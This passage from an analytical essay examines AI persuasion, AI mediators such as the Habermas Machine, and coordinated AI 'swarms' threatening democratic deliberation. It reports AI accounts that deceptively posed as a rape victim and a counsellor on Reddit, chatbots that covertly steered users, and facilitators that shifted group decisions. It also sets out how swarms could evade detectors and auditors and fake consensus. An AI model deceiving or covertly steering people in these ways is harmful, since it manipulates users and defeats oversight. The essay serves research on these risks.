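Sceptics of mass persuasion mostly accept the laboratory results, including those of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems beat expert human persuaders, but they doubt that anyone can reproduce the conditions outside the lab. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part; getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if these systems were as powerful as the experiments suggest, their effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects.

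In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more hesitantly. Linch places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to a general impression of its real-world effects than to "quite contrived" experiments. The donation experiment, for instance, involved only fractions of a pound, so it may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

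The field experiment is the best evidence for this side because it measured the gap between the laboratory and ordinary use in the same group of people. Tadepalli's argument from absence is good evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones. With 2,566 people in its main comparison, the field experiment was too small to distinguish a one-point change in support from no change, so someone looking at election results or opinion polls could not detect one either.

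Linch also describes a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on similar arguments by having contractors rate them, the model ranked only around the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. Ethical rules keep such deception out of most experiments, so laboratory results may sometimes understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. But the case also fits Simon's point, because the forum's users had come looking for arguments and the AI didn't have to win their attention.

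People who worry more about steering point out that someone may rely on the same assistant for years, while an experiment lasts weeks. The eight-week experiment with covert argument offers little evidence that the effects build up, since they stayed flat from week to week and extra exposure did not increase them. But the experiment cannot rule out a slow change over years, or the effect of an assistant that slants its answers on dozens of connected questions.

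Trust might make people easier to steer. In the field experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, but the difference could well be due to chance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives a different reason to expect a familiar assistant to have more influence. An AI tried to change participants' minds on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and the researchers told some of them that they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people think an AI cannot hold a real opinion or change its position, so they see little point in objecting. If the same is true of politics, experiments that conceal whether the persuader is a person or an AI may understate how much a chatbot influences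 people who know it is an AI.

Close votes are the strongest reason to take small effects seriously. Naaman told Science News that to flip a single election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". About seven million people voted there in 2024, so 20,000 is roughly 0.3% of the vote. By the reach formula, an open conversation that shifts votes by 21 points would have to reach about 1.4% of voters, provided all of them started on the other side. A large company could do that, but it would need to know in advance that the race would be this close. Many other things can move a vote by 0.3 points, from the weather to a candidate's bad week. The reason to worry about a chatbot's owner is that it could deliberately push many close races in the same direction at once.

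An owner who steered users through a chatbot would leave evidence, because the slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for changes. A large fixed set of requests such as IssueBench would suit these audits well, and could catch slants introduced in training, which publishing the system prompt would not reveal. The audits might still miss a chatbot that adapts to what each user believes. In the field experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor using a new account, whose opinions the chatbot didn't know, could have found nothing wrong.

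## An AI mediator that models a whole group

An AI mediator writes a single text for a whole group to endorse, whereas a chatbot that steers its users works on them one at a time. The mediator might reconcile people's interests, as Street imagined, but it could also present its own slant to every member as the group's common position. The best-studied example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

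### How the Habermas Machine works

The members of the group, usually five people, never talk to each other. They deal only with the mediator:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model takes each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the candidates.
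4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement, and the system goes through steps 2 to 4 again with the criticisms added.

In the experiments, the system ran this simulated election several times per round. The participants could then vote only on the winning statements, which they ranked.

The second model gives every statement a score for every person. If statements A and B have scores *a* and *b* for someone, the estimated chance that she prefers A is

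1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A lead of 3 gives a 95% chance and a lead of 0.2 gives 55%. The predicted ranking keeps only the order, so a 55% chance counts as much as a 95% chance.

Suppose three residents of the town are discussing the main street. Statement A would close it to cars, B would close it at weekends only, and C would leave it open and add crossings. The system predicts these rankings:

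| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | A | B | C |
| Shopkeeper | C | B | A |
| Driver | B | C | A |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so a simple vote would be a tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. The shopkeeper and the driver prefer B to A, and the parent and the driver prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons by two to one and is chosen. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the method would compare the strength of the chains of victories. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when a model drafts the same compromise in several wordings.

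This requires less theory of mind than Street's examples. The system predicts how each resident will react to a text, but it doesn't need to model what the shopkeeper thinks of the driver.

### What the experiments found

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues (2024) recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length.

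Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's opening summary also reports greater "perceived fairness", but the judges' ratings showed no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The judges did think the AI's statements read less like the writer's personal opinion.

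The deliberation also changed what people thought. Group agreement, meaning the gap between the shares of members on each side, rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises agreement by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one switch for every five questions. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation produces the effect whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

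The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Views shifted in a consistent direction on five questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier, while views on Brexit did not change.

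Later studies of AI mediation have had mixed results. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that AI mediators suggested more trade-offs and reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did, but there was only marginal evidence that they helped people find better deals. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among their members. An AI facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

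### What happens to dissent

A mediator that seeks the widest approval could get it by leaving out whatever the minority cares about. The Habermas Machine did not seem to do this. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues estimated where each text lay between "yes" and "no", and found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

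Even so, members moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more influence on the statement than its share of the group and still lose supporters. The measure also does not show whether the statement includes the minority's reasons. A statement could lean towards the shopkeeper's side without mentioning her worry about deliveries.

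Larger groups are harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. These models wrote summaries without a simulated election, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would fail in the same way. However, the Habermas Machine's own experiments used at most five opinions at a time.

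The designers respond to this problem in a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They accept that a system seeking approval from a large group might write short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which makes the process easier to check than one summary of 1,000 opinions. However, small losses in a minority's weight would compound. If each of the three stages kept 80% of that weight, a 30% minority would end up with about 15%.

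Some critics object to the goal of increasing agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine built to maximise agreement is based on a misreading of the theory it is named after. The designers reply that common ground can include a shared account of what people disagree about. This is a good answer for a statement that records the disagreement, but a weaker one for the changes in people's own views, which the 2024 paper presents as a reduction in division. More agreement is not always an improvement, because people can agree on something mistaken.

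Getting dissent into the discussion may not be enough to protect it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI system relayed the junior's views in its own words, participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. Across all conditions, the final decision matched the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases.

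### Can a mediator steer the group?

Whoever runs a mediator can influence the result at several points. If the model never drafts statement B, the three residents choose between A and C, and C wins two to one, even though nobody has lied to them or miscounted a vote. Whoever runs the mediator could also change how it predicts rankings, or replace the voting rule with one that gives some people's objections more weight.

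The participants' vote limits this power, because a statement most of them dislike would probably lose. But an owner could still choose among compromises the group finds about equally acceptable.

Training might introduce an unintended slant. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still tended to shift opinions in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers also audited the Grok feature that explains posts on X. They found that its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, and traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions.

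They then modelled a network in which people repeatedly read each other's opinions through such an AI. Let λ be the weight that people give to their original opinion, *m* the share of an opinion that survives the AI's edit, and *s* the shift that one edit causes in the average opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, a simple version of the model gives a long-run shift of

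*s* × (1 − λ) / (1 − (1 − λ)*m*).

With *m* at 0.9 and λ at 0.2, the final shift is almost three times the effect of one edit. With λ at 0.5, it is slightly smaller than the effect of one edit, so the slant grows only if people listen to others more than to themselves. People who have come together to find agreement may well listen to others more.

The 2024 paper tested the Habermas Machine for bias. In the citizens' assembly, groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way, and Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. The test is useful, but it could miss a slant that affected every group alike, because it compares groups that all had the same mediator. It would also miss a slant that worked through emphasis without changing a statement's overall position.

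No published experiment appears to have given a mediator a hidden preference and checked whether a group of people noticed. The closest is probably *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation budget among charities, sometimes with an AI facilitator and sometimes without. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity, but the Global Fund for Women received on average 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator and 3.8 points less with another. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave proposals, including unusual ones, more weight by repeatedly restating them.

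Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for steering, so their result needs replication. The participants showed little suspicion. They preferred having a facilitator and often said it made everyone feel heard, although people's shares of the conversation were as unequal as before and agreement did not significantly improve. People could therefore rate a mediator highly even while it shifted their group's decisions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours using such systems, recommends judging them by the quality of the deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

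Other evidence suggests that an AI facilitator told to stay neutral usually steers people only slightly. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested such a facilitator in discussions of contested motions, in two studies with 894 adults. Participants moved towards the motions by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the discussion itself may have caused some of that. The facilitator follows a readable rulebook and cites the rules behind each decision, so an auditor could check its behaviour. Neither study shows what a mediator could do if its owner wanted a particular result.

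The designers' main safeguard is that the system only makes proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject. This protects against slants that people can see. Tessler and colleagues (2026) leave open who should train and run a mediator and how to secure it against tampering.

### Votes that nobody cast

The system can also get someone's preferences wrong. Suppose the driver's written opinion is mostly about parking, and the model wrongly predicts that she prefers C to B. That one error makes C beat B by two to one and win the simulated election. She may never learn that the system cast this vote on her behalf. If she sees only C, she can criticise it, but she won't know there was a compromise she could ask for.

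Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Their rankings would then be less accurate than other people's, even though the voting rule treats all rankings equally. In 2024, the small model trained for this task predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model did, so a more powerful model would not necessarily solve the problem.

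The designers suggest several remedies. The system could show people its predictions and let them correct mistakes, ask questions when it is unsure, and take its uncertainty into account when it combines the rankings. Showing people their predicted rankings seems the most valuable, because they could then contest a guess that would otherwise be hidden. It would not stop people from misrepresenting their opinions to get a better result, a risk the designers also acknowledge.

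Some newer systems rely on inference even more. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that human attention limits how many can take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes the idea as AI standing in for people who don't show up. This could bring in residents who have no time for meetings. But an absent resident can't criticise a draft or notice that her representative has misunderstood her, so human approval is largely lost as a safeguard.

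### Use outside the laboratory

AI-assisted deliberation has already produced agreement in much harder circumstances than a paid experiment. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The process combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the resulting statements, which included joint demands to world leaders. However, the participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what the two publics would accept.

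Governments are trying similar tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists Taiwan's vTaiwan and the state programme Engaged California among projects that use software to organise thousands of contributions. In Britain, the think tank Demos and its partners are running a €1 million trial called Waves. More than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden took part in its first phase, on adult social care, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*.

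An AI mediator could also skew who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a German study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. If sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will find common ground only among people who trust it.

Heavy use might also leave citizens less able to manage without a mediator. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies build the skills and relationships people need for democracy, and that these take practice to maintain. Users of the Habermas Machine practise explaining and criticising, but they never have to face the person they disagree with. The machine's designers accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, and say it is unknown whether a policy can last without that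 trust and empathy.

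## Coordinated AI agents and the appearance of agreement

An AI mediator starts from opinions that members of a group have written down. Someone who controls enough fake accounts can make a group appear to agree without consulting its members. Operators of simple bots have tried this for years by making many accounts repeat one message. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could make this false agreement far more convincing. The 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa, and Pennycook and Rand, who ran the first experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories.

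### What makes a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's replies,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

They think five advances make this plausible. One operator could run thousands of personas that mostly adjust to local conditions and only occasionally synchronise with a central system, so there may be no clear chain of command to trace. The agents could map who is connected to whom and tailor their approach to each community's beliefs. They could use local slang and post at irregular times, which would defeat detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. They could test millions of small variations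 on a message and spread whichever worked best. And because they can run around the clock, they could settle into a community and shift its conversation slowly, which would be tiring and expensive with human operators.

Only some of what coordinated AI agents do involves modelling minds. Tailoring a message to a community requires a rough idea of what its members believe, and faking agreement well requires an idea of what they believe about each other. Agents can be persistent and act in large numbers without either.

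### What has happened and what might

Schroeder and colleagues present both evidence and forecasts in the paper, and try to distinguish them. The table separates the two for the main ways they expect swarms to harm democracies.

| Route to harm | Already documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Simple bots repeat messages to make them look popular | Distinct, believable personas create the illusion of a majority in many communities at once |
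| Separate realities | AI writes tailored text and has changed firmly held beliefs in experiments | Each group gets its own version of events, which makes agreement between groups harder |
| Harassment | People carry out conventional trolling | Thousands of personas adapt their abuse to a target's reactions until the target leaves public life |
| Loss of trust | Trust in media, science and government has fallen sharply | People who know that much online speech may be fake stop trusting real users too |
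| Polluted AI training data | Pro-Kremlin websites appear to have been built for web crawlers more than for readers | False stories become fixed in later AI models |

Almost everything specific to swarms is in the right-hand column. The documented cases show that the parts exist, but Schroeder and colleagues describe no campaign that met all five conditions of their definition. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims that may materialize", most likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. In a 2025 draft they were less cautious. They called for urgent action before swarms became "fully entrenched" and wrote, without the conditions, that the new capabilities "convert into" harms. The published version is easier to defend, but it gives readers less idea of how likely these harms are.

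If fake posts flood a platform, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts and verification badges, so celebrities and politicians would be heard instead of ordinary people. Other users may retreat into private groups. Schroeder and colleagues see advantages in this because small groups can keep better order, but members would meet fewer people who disagree with them.

### How much a thousand opinions are worth

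A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to erode that independence. The town's 101 residents lost all independence when they adopted one chatbot's answer. Much weaker links between people's errors also greatly reduce a crowd's accuracy.

Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how much trade the shops would lose if the main street closed to cars, and a typical estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate is typically off by only 0.6 points. But suppose 5% of the variation in the errors comes from something all the residents have read, such as one misleading post. Any two residents' errors then have a correlation, *r*, of 0.05. The errors' independent parts still mostly cancel, but the shared part doesn't, so the average is typically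 off by 4.5 points, about the same as the average of 20 independent estimates.

In general, *n* opinions whose errors have correlation *r* carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. To see why, start with the variance, which measures how widely errors scatter. Averaging *n* independent errors divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each person's error now partly repeats those of the *n* − 1 others. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would scatter just as much.

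| Correlation | 1,000 opinions are worth | 1,000,000 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

Adding people soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. McCaul (2026) notes this limit in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, a mathematical study of how populations and institutions respond to each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already described such limits as "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

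Swarms may be to blame for only part of this loss, because most of it comes with the first small amount of correlation, and real neighbours are never fully independent. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.05, a swarm that doubled it would cut the town's effective size from 20 to 10, rather than from 1,000 to 10. However, the formula assumes that the shared error could fall in either direction. A swarm's operator chooses the direction, so the same error would recur in vote after vote.

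For yes-or-no votes, the formula is only a rough guide. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI advice on trading, points out that even with three voters, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right. But correlation still causes a similar kind of loss. When the town's 101 residents judged independently, their majority was right about 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.05, that falls to roughly 80%.

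Correlation also makes agreement misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. In simulations, they were unanimously wrong about once in 2,000 questions when their correlation on an underlying scale was 0.2, and about once in 66 when it was 0.5. If one person secretly controls all 14, they are all wrong 30% of the time, or whenever that person wants them to be. A resident who finds 14 accounts agreeing about the shops can't tell whether they are independent, correlated or controlled by one person.

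Different AI systems are poor substitutes for independent people even when nobody coordinates them. In *Unanimously Bullish*, the errors of three AI votes had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families and found that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a few other chatbots may therefore get much less independent confirmation than it seems.

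### How false signals could start or stop a movement

Besides harming a group's judgement, false consensus can change what people do, since many people act only when they think enough others will.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account of how this works. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. In the paper's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one person.

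If *a* is the share of the crowd acting at one moment and *F*(*a*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *a*, then *F*(*a*) is the share acting at the next moment. The process stops when

*F*(*a*) = *a*.

In the first crowd, each person who joins leads another to join, until everyone has. In the second, one person acts, but everyone else has a threshold above 1, so no one joins. The crowds differ by only one person, so what a group does can be a bad guide to what its members want. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

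People online usually can't count how many others are acting, so they have to estimate it from what they see, which a swarm can change. In the stalled crowd, a single fake rioter would make the count look like two. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, bringing the true count to three, and the riot would spread to all 100 even if the fake rioter disappeared at that point.

Stopping a movement is just as easy in this model. In the crowd where everyone would have rioted, persuading the others that the first person isn't real would be enough to prevent the riot. Schroeder and colleagues expect genuine users to be dismissed as bots in this way. Harassment would also work, because the people who speak first have the lowest thresholds, and driving a few of them out of public life could silence many others who were never abused.

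The model probably exaggerates how much one person matters. In Granovetter's version people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them act a little unpredictably, so that someone with threshold *T* joins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *L* is the percentage already acting and a larger *m* means less randomness. With *m* at 0.2, people deviate from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. But when one person in 100 is acting, each of the two people with threshold 2 now has a 45% chance of joining at every step, so the gap that stopped the riot soon closes. In their simulations most of the fragility disappeared, and the effect of randomness was stronger in larger groups. Randomness could even start a movement that had no one willing to go first.

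This suggests that a movement with wide support would usually get past small tricks, such as one missing person or one false accusation. A large, sustained false impression is more worrying. In the town, 700 of 1,000 adults wanted the street closed, each would speak up only if she thought at least 40% agreed, and the forum convinced everyone that only 20% did. Using the same formula, with believed support in place of the percentage acting, each supporter has a 1.8% chance of speaking at any moment, so about 13 of the 700 would be speaking. Nearly all of them would speak if they knew the true figure. A swarm meant to silence a majority would therefore need to keep apparent support well below people's thresholds for as long as the question was open, and lasting identities and constant activity would help it do that.

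But nobody knows real people's thresholds, and both papers use invented distributions. They show that false signals could have large effects on a group even if its members' opinions never change, but not how often real groups are vulnerable to this.

### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were randomly paired, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice, and nobody asked them to agree as a group, but every group soon settled on one name.

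The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name and made up between 15% and 35% of each group. In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

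The confederates did not need a theory of mind. They repeated one word whatever anyone else did, and the others adopted it because they kept losing money when they failed to match it. This fits the finding that AI can persuade people effectively while modelling them very little.

An operator would have to add about 333 fake accounts to the town's 1,000 adults to make up a quarter of its forum, or 33 if only 100 residents post. That would cost very little. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) cites an estimate that roughly one in five accounts or posts in online conversations about major events is already automated. That is close to a 25% threshold, but those accounts don't all belong to one operator or push in one direction.

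There are also good reasons not to apply the 25% figure to politics. Centola and colleagues say it is not a universal value. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name for a face over another, and the game paid them to match whoever they met. Residents who care about the street have a reason to hold out, and they lose nothing by disagreeing with a stranger on a forum. Centola and colleagues calculated that an only slightly larger minority could move people who favoured the old convention, but this result comes from their model, not the experiment. Earlier theories and observations had put the critical share between 10% and 40%.

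The result seems most relevant to conventions in the narrow sense, such as which words are acceptable, how rude people may be, or which topics are normal to raise. People want to match each other on these and mostly don't mind which convention they settle on. A swarm might change what a community considers acceptable to say long before it changed what anyone thought about the street.

### Conventions among AI agents

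In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) later ran the same game with AI agents. They put copies of a language model in groups, usually of 24, and had them pair off and choose letters of the alphabet as names. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on one letter, mostly within about 15 rounds.

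Some letters won more often than expected by chance, even when the models had no initial bias towards them, because a bias emerged as the agents interacted. In one two-letter game, an agent's first two choices were evenly balanced on average, but by the third round it slightly favoured M over Q when its history was mixed, and later rounds amplified this bias.

When Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, the share needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on the model and the letter. The share was as low as 2% (one agent in a group of 48) with one version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, and as high as 67% with an older version. Agents running a third version abandoned the weaker of two conventions without any committed agents.

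*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how such groups behave as they grow. Running thousands of copies of a model in conversation would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose either of two words after every possible history of up to five rounds, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in every run.

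Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Testing one agent, or even a few dozen, may therefore reveal little about how thousands will behave.

Schroeder and colleagues worry that agents in a swarm could develop their own norms and drop the limits their designers set, which would make them harder for defenders to predict. They would also be harder for their operator to predict, so a propaganda campaign whose accounts drift towards a message nobody ordered may not work better than one that follows a script.

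The finding may matter more for agents that nobody intended to be malicious. If many people let AI assistants negotiate or moderate for them, the assistants might settle on a convention that no user chose and no single assistant would have favoured. Neither study tested groups that included people, so it is unknown how far people would follow such a convention.

### What simulated agents can show about people

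Ashery and colleagues warn against treating a population of AI agents as a model of a human community, and say that they do not use their agents as stand-ins for human participants. In Centola and colleagues' experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention. Among the AI agents, the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, so a researcher who used agents to predict human behavior could get very different answers by choosing a different model.

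Simulations can still show that a mechanism is sufficient. Agents that interact in pairs, with short memories and no view of the whole group, can produce a shared convention, and a stubborn minority can overturn it. This happens in people and in several unrelated models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on much that is peculiar to human minds. But of the biases that Flint and colleagues found, the standard mathematical model of the naming game produces only the strengthening of an existing preference. The creation and reversal of preferences depended on which language model they used, and there is no good reason yet to expect those effects in people.

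These studies are also less independent than they look. All three use the same naming game, and the mathematician Andrea Baronchelli co-wrote all of them, as well as the warning in *Science*. A different team using a different task would add more evidence than a fourth naming game study, though the overlap isn't a reason to distrust the existing results.

Schroeder and colleagues propose simulating swarms on artificial social networks to test detectors, and they say this may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave. Simulation seems a fair way to learn what the fake accounts would post, since a real swarm would consist of the same sort of agent. It is a much more doubtful guide to how the public would react, because finding out whether people would believe the accounts requires studies of people.

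### Attention, suspicion and the platforms' interests

The best evidence against the warning is in the paper. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Getting noticed is hard, and using AI to write more posts doesn't increase the time people spend reading them.

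Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation relied on people, who were costly, slow and unable to test many versions of a message. They add that it also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, so a lack of persuasion doesn't mean it failed entirely. The first reply is only partly convincing. It explains why AI would produce better material, but the 2016 operation was limited at least partly by its audience. Being able to join existing communities and push posts up the rankings with fake likes might ease that limit, but the paper doesn't measure how well either would work. The second reply makes the warning hard to test. If persuading people and confusing them both count as success, critics need to know what would count as failure. Measuring trust before and after a campaign would help.

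Getting attention may also be less of an obstacle when the target audience is small. A council clerk who reads every comment on the street plan will read the fake ones, and so will a journalist looking for local opinion. An operator who misleads these few readers about what residents want can distort a decision without reaching the residents.

Readers may also discount what strangers say. Most people know that bots exist, and Schroeder and colleagues count growing scepticism towards unverified content among the trends that could limit the harm. But they argue that swarms could earn trust by using accounts that keep the same identity for months and talk like locals. That is plausible, but the persuasion experiments offer little support for it. In the eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, greater trust in the platform was associated with a slightly larger effect, but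 this could easily have been due to chance.

Scepticism has a drawback too. If the town's residents assume that half of all supportive posts are fake, 700 real supporters will look like 350, fewer than the 400 that each of them needs to see. The majority would fall silent even if no swarm had posted anything. This is the most persuasive part of the argument about trust, since it requires only that people believe swarms are common. It also means that exaggerated warnings about swarms could cause some of the same harm as the swarms themselves.

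Platforms lose money if fake accounts drive users away, which gives them a reason to step in. Schroeder and colleagues accept this but doubt that companies would go very far. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users won't leave a platform over sophisticated bots they can't recognise. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to keep fake activity at a level that users will tolerate. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but it leaves out advertisers, who gain nothing from showing adverts to bots and might press for stricter limits if they could measure the problem.

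Schroeder and colleagues think swarms with good aims would be at a disadvantage against harmful ones, because outrage and fear spread better than civil argument and because well-meaning operators would not allow themselves to impersonate people. Even if the two sides were evenly matched, the town's residents still couldn't learn each other's opinions from the forum. With 300 fake supporters and 300 fake opponents, the balance of opinion might look about right, but a resident would have no way of knowing that and would have to ask her neighbours in person what they thought.

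## Influence operations that have used AI

AI swarms are still mostly a forecast, but people who run influence operations already use AI, and developers and researchers have documented many cases. The records show fairly well who ran each operation and what it produced, but seldom whether it changed anyone's mind. The usual point of comparison is Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election, which predates generative AI.

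### The 2016 baseline

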